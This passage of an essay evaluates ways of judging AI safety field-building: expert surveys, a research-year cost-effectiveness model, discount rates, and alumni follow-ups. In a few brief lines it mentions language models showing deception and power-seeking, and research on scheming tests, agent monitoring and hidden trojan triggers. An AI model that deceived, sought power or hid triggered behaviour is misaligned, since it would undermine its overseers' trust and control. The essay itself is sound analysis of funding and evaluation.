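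Who was asked seems to have affected the answers. The movement builders gave AI safety between about 5% and 45% of EA's money, with an average of 26.8%, while the AI safety experts had said 20% to 100%. The questions also differed, since the later one covered five years and left out talent. But you'd expect people who work on a problem to want more resources for it, and a reader who saw only one of the two surveys would be misled about what "the experts" think.

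Agreement that EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas fell by over one point on a seven-point scale between the two rounds (p = 0.002). The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but as Rethink Priorities points out, it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the forum had invited different people. The 2024 respondents strongly agreed that AI safety should include many people who are not into EA.

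They rated leadership and strategy as the most valuable skill to recruit for, at 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training as the least valuable, at 3.0. Management, policy expertise and media skills also did well. Rethink Priorities then asked how valuable excellent outreach to various groups would be, compared with the same outreach to undergraduates at top universities. The median answers were:

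- 7.5 times as valuable for very wealthy people
- 5.5 times for sympathetic media
- 5 times for current policymakers
- 1.5 to 2 times for various groups of students and academics

The organisers had invited some participants because they worked in fundraising or communications, which may be why wealthy people and the media ranked highest.

Rethink Priorities asked how much money would be as valuable to the EA community as one more person with the potential of a typical hire. The average answer was about $2 million for a junior person and $7.3 million for a senior one. Taken literally, this means that a project with a 10% chance of bringing in one junior recruit a year could justify an annual budget of $200,000, a standard almost any movement-building project would meet.

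There are good reasons not to take this figure literally. Individual answers differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so a few very high ones can dominate the average. The same respondents valued getting their first choice for a junior job, rather than their second, at only about $89,000. One commenter divided the value of a recruit by this kind of figure and objected that a career would have to contain an absurd number of jobs (about 23, on these numbers). Rethink Priorities replied that the right comparison is with the value of filling a job that would otherwise stay empty, which makes a recruit worth about five jobs. The commenter's comparison is closer if a strong runner-up would have taken the recruit's job, and Rethink Priorities' is closer if nobody would have.

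Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey. Two of them said afterwards that they felt rushed, and one would have preferred a working group for the questions about the value of talent. Rethink Priorities thought the questions were hard mostly because the subject is hard. Nobody has a considered view on the dollar value of an unknown person's career, so asking more people in the same way wouldn't help much.

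### Asking employers

Employers are more reliable when they describe their own vacancies. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations described whom they struggle to hire. They named good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The programme they recommended most often was a BlueDot course, followed by the Talos Fellowship and then MATS. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many leaders gave each answer, so the shortage of Mandarin speakers could affect three organisations or thirty.

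Information security is missing from that list, but the 2023 respondents may still have been right about whom the field should reach out to. The employers said which jobs they found hard to fill, and an organisation with no security team won't report difficulty hiring for one.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical work. Their main complaint was a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others. One senior person can only mentor a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need almost no supervision. They are also very wary of hiring the wrong person, so they rely on having worked with a candidate before or on the word of a colleague they trust. A promising newcomer whom nobody in the field has worked with is at a big disadvantage, even where an organisation has money to hire.

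Some larger organisations had enough people to supervise new staff, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring, so more mentors wouldn't help them grow.

MATS and 80,000 Hours can seem to give beginners opposite advice because their advice is largely about different roles. 80,000 Hours tells its readers that they don't need ten years of experience, and several of its respondents thought that a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship. But these respondents excluded technical research, the subject of most of MATS's interviews. Junior researchers and junior operations managers therefore face quite different job markets, and a movement builder should decide which group a programme is for before drawing on either source.

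The interviews also give fairly specific advice about programme design:

- Fellowships could give each graduate a structured evaluation from the mentor, covering things like speed and independence. Ordinary academic references are almost worthless to employers because every professor praises every student.
- Some organisations want to observe candidates for longer, because a three-month project often doesn't separate independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.
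- Others want four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but produce less research.
- People going into policy need direct experience of government, for example in a congressional office, because much of what they have to know can't be learned by reading.

The second and third of these conflict, because a long programme is better for judging independence and a short one is better for finding out whether someone fits a particular team. Compromising on a two-month fellowship would therefore be a mistake.

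MATS has an interest in these answers, since the interviews present fellowships as a crucial route into jobs. It also chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. The finding about supervisors is more credible than most because it isn't very flattering to MATS. If the field is short of people who can supervise, a programme that mainly produces more juniors may be adding to the number waiting for supervision.

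### Rating a list of options

Surveys can also ask the same questions about every option and compare the scores, which requires options of a similar size. Rethink Priorities dealt with that problem in an AI governance survey in October and November 2022, commissioned by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It asked 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 (47%) answered, a higher response rate than the 2023 forum survey's 35%.

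The survey was about intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a particular project. Rethink Priorities gave the example of "develop better or cheaper malaria vaccines" in global health. In movement building, an example would be "more people who can supervise safety research". "Grow the field" is too vague to rate, and "run a ten-week course for research managers in London" is so specific that respondents would mostly be judging the course.

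Rethink Priorities at first gave access to the results only on request. It later opened them to anyone with the link, but still expects readers to follow its policy on sharing the information. A reader asked why the announcement didn't summarise the findings. There can be good reasons not to share views about governance strategy widely, and some experts may answer candidly only if their views aren't widely shared. But this makes newcomers, who most need to know what experts think, less likely to come across the results.

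A public ranking came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, covered 105 areas of technical research, from formal verification to protecting AI hardware. They invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had published in those areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent picked the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), on two statements:

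- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of additional funding over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each area and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The table shows the top four areas and two others, with the number of raters in brackets.

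| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
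| Finding hidden abilities in models | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The exact order means very little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", its importance score would have been 4.67 and its promise score 19.83, putting it third. A "neutral" answer would have put it sixth. The broader pattern is more robust. Testing and monitoring scored well across many areas, while traditional machine learning theory scored badly.

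The results also depend heavily on how tractability is defined. Respondents considered access control as important as testing for deception, but doubted that spending $10 million on it over two years would achieve much. A funder with $200 million and ten years to spend should interpret the same ratings quite differently. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this and list the important but less tractable areas separately.

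A subtler problem is that different people rated different areas. Researchers tend to think well of the topic they chose to work on, so an area with enthusiastic specialists can score higher than one with pessimistic specialists, even if an outsider would rank them the other way round. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check who was rating their own work. They found it encouraging that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area highly on both measures, but this is less encouraging if respondents were rating their own areas.

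### Adapting the ratings to movement building

O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and didn't rate field-building projects, but their method would transfer fairly easily. Someone could list 20 projects, such as a residency for chiefs of staff, a beginners' course and a video series for voters, and ask experts to rate two statements about each. The first might be "If this project met its aims, it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI." The second, to measure the marginal value of money, might be "An additional $1 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress towards those aims."

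The survey would need some changes. Its rating scale has no option for harm, so a project that half the experts consider excellent and half consider dangerous could come out as mediocre. A separate question about the chance of net harm would fix this, and is especially important for public outreach. Every respondent should also rate every project, which is realistic with 20 projects but not with 105. Respondents should say which projects they work on or fund, so that the analyst can check whether the ranking changes when their ratings of those projects are removed.

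The scores also can't show how much better one project is than another. Two projects can both get a 5 for importance if everyone agrees that each would significantly reduce risk, even if one would reduce it ten times as much as the other. Asking respondents to divide an imaginary $10 million among the 20 projects would reveal more about how large these differences are, and respondents would have to give other projects less to give a favourite more.

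Importance remains the hardest part to rate, because people with different theories of change can agree about what a project will achieve and still disagree about how much it matters. Readers couldn't tell from the ratings alone why the experts disagreed.

### What people say when they aren't given a list

Interviews are better for getting explanations. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports 17 interviews he conducted for the safety research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent one, and whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

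There was no consensus about the mistakes. The most common criticisms were:

- Nine people thought the community had relied too much on theoretical arguments.
- Eight thought it was too insular.
- Six criticised how it communicates with the wider world.
- Five thought that the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad.
- Four said that too many people adopt the views of a few leaders.
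- Three said the community had long underestimated public outreach and government policy.
- Three thought that campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause.

McLean didn't raise every topic in every interview, so these counts aren't votes. "Nine people" means that at least nine held the view and found it important enough to mention. The other eight may have agreed, disagreed or not thought of it, so it would be wrong to put a Wilson interval around 9 out of 17.

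The interviews are valuable for the details behind the counts. Six people criticised the community's messaging, and a rating question would probably have grouped them together. But four of them thought some voices were too extreme or weird, while the researcher David Krueger thought people were too afraid of dramatic phrases like "AI might take over". A group that hired a communications director because "experts agree that messaging is bad" would not know what to tell the director to do.

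The eight who found the community insular also wanted different things. Two wanted better relations with people who work on AI ethics, two wanted more contact with academia, two wanted more respect for other disciplines such as the social sciences, and two disliked the jargon. Each suggests a different project. A conference for academics, for example, would not help someone put off by terms like "p(doom)".

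Interviews also let people explain the circumstances behind a decision. Evan Hubinger agreed that the best safety research is now empirical, but pointed out that researchers did much of the theoretical work before there were highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. On that view, the theory was a reasonable choice, and the lesson for today's programmes is to keep checking whether their curriculum is out of date.

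McLean chose interviewees partly for seniority and diversity of opinion, and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several interviewees criticised it. He also grouped the remarks himself, and another interviewer might have counted them differently. It would be sensible to start with interviews like these, use them to write the options, and then have a larger group rate those options. O'Brien and colleagues consulted about 15 experts on their list of research directions before the survey, and respondents still suggested 16 that weren't on it.

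### Whether the experts are right

Surveys can show what experts think and where they disagree, but not whether they are right. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if the experts got their views from the same source. McLean's interviewees worried about this, and one suspected that many people defer to others without realising it. If 15 of 19 respondents want more outreach to a group because they all read the same influential essay, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the essay's argument. Researchers could check for this by asking respondents why they hold a view and what would change their mind.

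It would also help to know how earlier answers turned out. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* drew on 31 interviews from early 2024, and a commenter on the newer MATS study asked how well that report had held up. John Teichman, who conducted the newer interviews, replied that MATS hadn't formally assessed it. His impression was that the types of researcher it described were still useful but demand was shifting between them, and he suggested checking again in two years.

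Some of the new predictions are specific enough to check. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected people who create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. By the end of 2027, these organisations' job adverts and hires should show whether they acted on this. That would test only whether employers can predict their own hiring, not whether the hiring reduces risk, but it would still be useful to a movement builder planning a two-year programme.

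Other objections to surveys are harder to settle, such as that nobody knows in advance which experts to ask. Surveys of participants, such as Coefficient Giving's on what led people into the field, avoid part of this problem because participants report on their own past. Organisers could also make expert surveys more accountable by asking for dated forecasts, such as how many supervisor jobs will stay open for more than six months in 2027, and publishing each group's forecasting record before asking for its advice again.

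## Modelling cost-effectiveness in research years

Expert ratings can rank projects, but they can't show whether the best is twice or a hundred times as good as the next. To find out, someone has to estimate how much each project produces per dollar, using the same unit for all of them. The Center for AI Safety commissioned what is probably the fullest public set of such estimates, and released it with the code in July 2023. The estimates cover programmes as different as a fellowship for high-school students and a social event at a machine learning conference.

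The modellers hoped that explicit numbers would help the centre divide its budget and help organisations with different priorities find out which assumption they disagreed about. They estimated how much research each programme leads to, rather than how much it lowers the risk of a catastrophe, because estimating the risk would have required strong assumptions about how research turns into safety. Data on how many people become researchers and what they work on are also easier to collect and arrive sooner.

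### The unit and the formula

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist must be working now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to build AI systems that attackers can't fool with specially designed inputs. A year of research counts for more or less than one QARY depending on how it compares with this standard.

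*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives a formula for what one participant produces over a career:

QARYs per participant = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt

- S is scientist-equivalence, the value of an hour of this person's work compared with an hour of a research scientist's. The centre sets it at 10 for professors and 0.1 for engineers and PhD students.
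- A is ability compared with the average machine learning researcher.
- L is the amount of research the person does at time t, where 1 is full time.
- R is the relevance of the person's topic, where adversarial robustness is 1.
- P is productivity compared with the person's career peak.
- D is the time discount. The centre values research a year from now 20% less than research today, so D(t) = 0.8ᵗ.
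- K is the probability that the person still works in AI.

The integral adds up the product of the last five terms over 60 years. The model treats S and A as constant, so they stay outside the integral. However, a PhD student's value rises to about 0.67 after graduation, mostly because a few graduates become professors.

The modellers apply the formula twice, once with the programme and once without it. They add up the difference over all participants to get the programme's benefit, then divide that by the cost in millions of dollars to get the cost-effectiveness.

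They illustrate this with an imaginary programme that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers. All of them are average scientists who work full time at their peak for 60 years and never leave AI, and there is no time discount. Without the programme they would all work on topics that are irrelevant to safety. With it, each has a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness, so each produces

1 × 1 × ∫₀⁶⁰ 1 × 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 1 dt = 0.6 QARYs.

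One hundred participants produce 60 QARYs at a cost of $0.1 million, or 600 QARYs per $1 million. In other words, the programme leads an average of one participant in a hundred to change topic for an entire career.

### How a $5,200 social produces 150 research years

The centre ran a social for people interested in safety at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The modellers started from the imaginary programme and reached an estimate for this event in four steps.

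| Step | What the modellers added | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Real cost and attendance | 180 | 34,000 |
| 2 | The mix of professors, scientists, engineers and students | 400 | 77,000 |
| 3 | The expected shift in research topics | 2,100 | 394,000 |
| 4 | Productivity, people leaving AI, and the time discount | 150 | 29,000 |

The first step raises the score from 600 to 34,000 because the imaginary programme cost $1,000 per person and the social event cost about $15. At 0.6 QARYs each, 180 QARYs corresponds to about 300 attendees. The modellers counted everyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee, and their estimate of that number was very rough.

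The second step more than doubles the score because of the professors. The average attendee counts as about 2.2 scientists at this step (400 / 180), so at least 13% or so of the attendees must have been professors. Professors therefore account for 60% or more of the step's benefit. If the centre had valued a professor at 3 scientists instead of 10, the estimate would have been at least 40% lower.

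In the third step, ability stays at 1, so the change comes entirely from relevance. A reader who went through the code found that the average attendee's relevance rises from about 0.21 to 0.26. The social therefore raises relevance by 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the imaginary programme, so the score is five times as high. The same rise of 0.05 would result if one attendee in 20 moved from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness, or if one in 200 moved to a topic that the centre considers ten times as relevant.

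The last step cuts the score by a factor of 14, and the time discount explains nearly all of the cut. When research loses 20% of its value each year, 60 years of it are worth only about 4.5 years of research today:

∫₀⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt = (1 − 0.8⁶⁰) / −ln 0.8 ≈ 4.5.

Multiplying the main inputs gives roughly the final figure: 300 attendees × 2.2 scientists × 0.05 × 4.5 years ≈ 150 QARYs. This is about half a QARY per attendee and more than two per professor.

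The reader who had gone through the code was surprised by the estimate of half a QARY per attendee, and wondered whether the centre knew of an especially valuable collaboration that began at the event. They also noticed that the code seemed to apply a rise of 0.2 to 103 people and spread the total over 400 attendees, while expected attendance elsewhere in the model was about 312. This mismatch could change the result by less than 30%, but the sources of the 103 and the 0.2 matter much more.

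They came from asking people with experience of such programmes what participants worked on before and after, then adjusting the answers for consistency. The modellers concede that this isn't a robust way to estimate such an important number. They recommend comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

That would be a clear improvement for a long course, but it might not help much with a social. If one attendee in 200 moves to a highly relevant topic, you'd expect one or two moves among 300 attendees, and researchers often change topics for other reasons. A study of a single event couldn't distinguish an effect of this size from chance. The centre would have to pool many events, or ask attendees directly whether the social changed their plans.

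### The ranking

The modellers applied the same method to other programmes for professionals and, in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, to four student programmes. They used two ways of paying for research directly as baselines. Here, a trojan is a harmful behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and can set off with a trigger.

| Programme | What it is | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
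| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | Social event at a conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power Aversion Prize (hypothetical) | Like the Trojan Detection Challenge, with less prize money and a more relevant topic | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | The NeurIPS workshop with $75,000 less prize money | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | Talks, and prizes for papers | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
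| Trojan Detection Challenge | Research competition at a conference | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | Pay for students who do safety research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: scientist | One year of research on trojans | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | An expensive, intensive group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: PhD student | Five years of research on trojans | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
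| MLSS | Summer course for undergraduates, since discontinued | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | Scholarships and a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Readers were puzzled that paying a scientist for one year could produce 84 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). The modellers assume that the money moves someone with ten times the average ability from an irrelevant topic to one with a relevance of 10, which makes 100 QARYs. Discounts for time and productivity reduce this to 84. PhD students get the same factor of 100, but they are about half as productive as they will be at their peak, count as a tenth of a scientist, and do much of their work years from now. The modellers' rough calculation for them was 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 years × 0.5 = 12.5 QARYs, and more exact numbers give 8.7.

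Another reader searched the code for the assumption of tenfold ability and found that every ability setting was 1. The multiplier must be applied somewhere, because the scientist would have scored 8.4 with an ability of 1. Outsiders can hardly check a model if they can't find an assumption that changes a result tenfold.

The professional programmes beat the baselines mainly because they cost far less per person: about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the challenge, compared with $500,000 and $250,000 for the baselines. To match the scientist's 170 QARYs per $1 million, the social would have to produce only about 0.003 QARYs per attendee, or five to six hours of standard research. It would still beat the scientist if the modellers had overestimated its effect a hundredfold, but not if its true effect were zero or negative.

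The student programmes differ in the same way. The results of the model's first step, where every student has the same value, imply that Atlas cost roughly $80,000 per student and the stipends roughly $2,000. The stipends also did well on every other factor, including how likely the students were to become researchers. The summer course did badly mainly because the modellers expected it to have little effect on its students' later choice of work.

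The estimates depend heavily on how relevant each research topic is judged to be. The Power Aversion Prize scores 25 times as high as the Trojan Detection Challenge, mostly because the centre considers power aversion 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and trojan detection only 10 times as relevant. The modellers assume that each competition shifts only 2% of the contenders' later research. They acknowledge that two plausible views about relevance could produce estimates of a programme's impact that differ more than a thousandfold.

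In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal estimates that in 2021 capacity building was several times, maybe ten times, as impactful as technical grantmaking at what is now Coefficient Giving, though better technical opportunities have since appeared. The model's baseline results seem to conflict with this, since the student group, a kind of programme Bergal's team funds, scores slightly lower than the scientist. But that scientist has ten times the average ability. A scientist of average ability would score 17, making the student group about eight times as cost-effective. The comparison therefore depends a lot on whether a funder can reliably find exceptional scientists who would otherwise do irrelevant work.

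### Why the centre didn't fund only socials

The table gives each programme's average cost-effectiveness at one budget, but a funder needs to know the marginal value. Spending $1 million as cost-effectively as the social would take about 190 socials with nearly 60,000 attendees in total, none of whom had been to one before. The modellers assume that each additional dollar attracts fewer people, and that this happens much sooner for a social than for a workshop or a prize. They calibrated this part of the model very informally and advise scepticism about its results for any budget except the default.

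The cheaper version of the workshop costs $35,000 and produces 250 QARYs, or about 7,000 per $1 million. The more expensive version spends another $75,000 on larger prizes and adds 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. The larger prizes are much less cost-effective than the rest of the workshop, but still far better than paying a scientist, if you accept the other assumptions. Someone with $110,000 should probably run the cheaper workshop and look for another project for the remaining $75,000.

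The social's budget is small enough that a sharp rise in labour costs could leave no money for participants, since about half of the $5,200 already pays for fixed costs such as planning. The model also values the organisers' time at ordinary wages. If good organisers are as hard to hire as 80,000 Hours reports, this leaves out the value of whatever else they could have organised that month.

### Research now or research in eight years

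The centre calls the 20% a year in D(t) the research discount rate, and also considered 30% plausible. It argues that new topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so a newcomer can do much more to steer a field of 3 people than a field of 300. For example, it suggests that mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) might now have 20% more researchers if people had started working on it a year earlier.

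Small differences in the discount rate compound into large ones over a student's education. An undergraduate about to start their third year would finish a PhD in about eight years. If research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, research then is worth 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 times as much as research now, so one research year today equals about 6 in eight years' time. But some people expect the best safety research to require more advanced models and better concepts. If they value research 20% more for each year it comes later, the factor is 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3, and one research year today equals only 0.23 of a year then. The same student's research is worth about 26 times as much on the second view as on the first.

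The modellers responded to the case for waiting by arguing that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, so research on them would probably apply to later systems. They added that benchmarks would remain useful even if the technology changed. Language models still dominate AI in 2026, so anyone who decided in 2023 to wait for a different technology would have missed three years of relevant work. However, the models of 2026 can do things that researchers couldn't study in 2023, such as carrying out long tasks as agents, which is some evidence in favour of waiting.

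The discount rate hardly affects the ranking among professional programmes, because all of them influence research straight away, but it matters when comparing them with student programmes. The last step of the model cut the score for undergraduate stipends from 18,000 to 340 and the score for the Trojan Detection Challenge from 5,500 to 390, putting the challenge ahead. The stipends rank first overall if the discount rate is very low. If it is very high, the student group ranks first among the student programmes, since some of its members are already doing PhDs. Atlas loses the most from discounting because its students are the youngest.

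Growth in the field offers a rough check on the 20%. McAleese's estimates imply that the field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. If the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, someone who joins a year later is worth 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71 times as much, a discount of 29%, which is close to the centre's upper figure. But this calculation assumes that newcomers mostly compete with the people already in the field. If the field lacks supervisors, as employers told MATS, a junior researcher might be worth more in two years, once there are more supervisors.

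AI timelines are a separate reason for discounting. Suppose that research by humans stops mattering when AGI arrives. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050, conditional on it arriving before 2100. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2050, one research year today is worth about 1.3 research years eight years from now. This alone would justify a discount rate of only 3%.

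*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, AI Futures Project, April 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If this continued for two years, AI systems would complete tasks 40 to 64 times as long as today's. Someone who concludes from this trend that AGI has an even chance of arriving within four years would treat one research year today as worth four research years eight years from now, a discount rate of about 16% a year.

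These figures don't directly contradict each other. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AI could take over most safety research and still be years from meeting that standard. The relevant forecast for a training programme is when AI will do the particular work the programme teaches, and neither a date for AGI nor a doubling time gives that directly. Two funders who disagree about stipends could at least put their own rates into the centre's code to see whether their timelines explain the disagreement or whether the funders also value the students differently.

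### What the model leaves out

The choice of unit causes some of the omissions. Work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders produces no QARYs, so a policy fellowship would have a cost but no benefit in the model. The modellers acknowledge this as the most important limitation and suggest setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other outcomes, such as how many research years one good policy adviser is worth. People would disagree wildly about this rate, but they already make the same trade-off whenever they choose between a research programme and a policy programme, and it would help if they wrote down the rate they were using.

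The model also leaves out the value of recruits who become movement builders. According to Bergal, Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and then joined the team. The formula would count the pilot's effect on any research he went on to do, but not the researchers MATS has supported since. The omission probably undervalues student groups in particular, since organising one is a way into movement building.

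Programmes also affect one another. A student might hear about safety through a university group and then need a stipend to spend a summer on research. If the student needed both to continue, the group and the stipend could each be credited with the whole career, and adding their benefits together would count it twice. The modellers say such interactions could turn out to be crucial, as could threshold effects, where a programme achieves little until it reaches a certain size.

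The model also leaves out harm. The lowest relevance in the published examples is 0, for topics with little bearing on safety. Habryka and Ngo would give some topics a negative value because they think that research meant to improve safety has sped up AI. The formula works with negative values as it is. If the social lowered its attendees' average relevance by 0.05 instead of raising it, it would destroy 150 QARYs, and because it costs little per head, it would be among the activities that do the most harm for the money spent.

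The modellers describe most of their assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency and for the beliefs of the centre's staff. The key organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the assumptions about it, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were deeply uncertain. The model also gives no credit for Atlas's aims beyond technical safety research. Its score of 4.7 is therefore weak evidence of whether Atlas was worthwhile overall, though it suggests that safety research alone couldn't justify the cost.

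One reader asked how the modellers had estimated the number of people who changed topics. They had used practitioners' estimates, and the reader said the model therefore turned some people's intuitions into decisions, which might be fine for the centre but wasn't obviously useful to anyone else. The modellers replied that the ranking of the professional programmes didn't depend much on topic changes. The effects of topic changes differed between programmes by a factor of about 2, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and average scientist-equivalence by about 7.

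The reader was right not to be persuaded, because the factor of 2 is itself one of the practitioners' guesses, and the modellers' reply only shows that the ranking follows from those guesses. If a workshop changes a hundred times as many minds as a social, which is conceivable when the workshop involves writing a paper and the social involves staying for five minutes, the workshop would easily be more cost-effective.

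Their tests of the student programmes have a similar weakness. They changed labour costs, fixed costs, job prospects and the gap in value between scientists and other researchers, and found the results surprisingly stable, with only one change moving any programme's score by a factor of three or more. But *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* calls these the less contentious parameters. Relevance and the discount rate affect the results far more. Another reader asked the modellers to say, for each main result, which inputs came from the centre's own views and which from evidence such as participant surveys. With such a list, the centre could see where collecting data would help most.

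### Later attempts

Nobody seems to have published a full successor that compares many programmes in one unit, but people have reused parts of the model. For example, one commenter combined the 20% discount rate with AI Safety Camp's cost per new researcher to get about 75 QARYs per $1 million, before allowing for the time newcomers take to start work. Analysts of public videos measure viewer-minutes instead, which can't be converted into research years without another guess.

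The most ambitious recent calculation concerns a single career. In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship built a calculator for the value of one more safety researcher. It covers the step that the centre's modellers avoided, from research to risk. With the default settings it works like this:

- The student graduates in 2029 and AGI arrives around 2033, which leaves 3.6 working years.
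- Junior researchers produce less than the average for the field, so these years count as 1.7.
- Each doubling of all the safety research done so far lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5% of its current level. The risk itself starts at 0.75%.
- Only 30% of the contribution is counterfactual, because someone else might have taken the job.

The result is worth $13.6 million in donations to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. To do as much good by donating, the student would have to give about $5.1 million a year. If the risk is 0.38%, as a group of forecasters with strong track records estimated, the required donation falls to about $2.5 million a year.

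The 5% came from a suggestion in a forum comment, and the student says nobody has measured it. Depending on this number, the whole field might lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3. Combining the calculator with the centre's model would be unwise. At $13.6 million for 1.7 research years, the 150 QARYs from the NeurIPS social would be worth over $1 billion. Correcting for the difference between the two units wouldn't make this figure believable, because errors in both models would still multiply.

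A reader of the calculator thought its biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm. The student proposed a 90% chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%. The reader replied that adjusting the inputs mattered less than having a theory of why some past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. This is good advice for movement builders too, because someone planning a workshop can't do much with a 10% chance of harm, but can choose the topic and speakers differently after working out how the harm would happen.

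## Following the people who took part

The Center for AI Safety's model relied on guesses about how many participants change what they work on. A programme can replace some of these guesses by finding out what its participants did afterwards. AI safety training programmes usually evaluate themselves this way. They survey their alumni or look them up online, and report what share now work in the field.

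That share doesn't measure the programme's counterfactual impact. Suppose that 80 of a fellowship's 100 graduates work in AI safety two years later. If 75 of them would have done so without the fellowship, it added 5 people to the field. If only 30 would have, it added 50. The fellowship's follow-up data would show 80 graduates in both cases, so telling them apart requires a comparison group of similar people who didn't take part. Such people are hard to find, because applicants are unusually interested in AI safety and fellowships pick those most likely to succeed.

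*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examines what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had published a comparison group of any kind. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, notes that these programmes are small and young and most of their staff have no training in evaluation.

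### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams, which work on a research project with a mentor. It is the only one of the 17 programmes that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy, released it in January 2024.

They first surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 people, about 10%, replied. Four called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer, so 4 out of 24 (17%) is probably too high an estimate of the share of participants the camp converted. If it converted nobody among those who didn't reply, the share is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

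Arb's researchers then looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. They found 21 who had published something on AI or AI safety since the camp and nothing before it, not counting the camp project or its follow-ups. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have continued without the camp. Removing them left 8 people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Holton estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

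That is somewhat overconfident. Even if all eight changed career because of the camp, chance alone gives a 70% interval of about 6% to 11%, which leaves hardly any room for mistakes in judging the eight. The method can also undercount, because it misses people who went into policy or operations and never published.

The cost per new researcher depends on this rate and on the camp's budget. The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants.

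| Yearly budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

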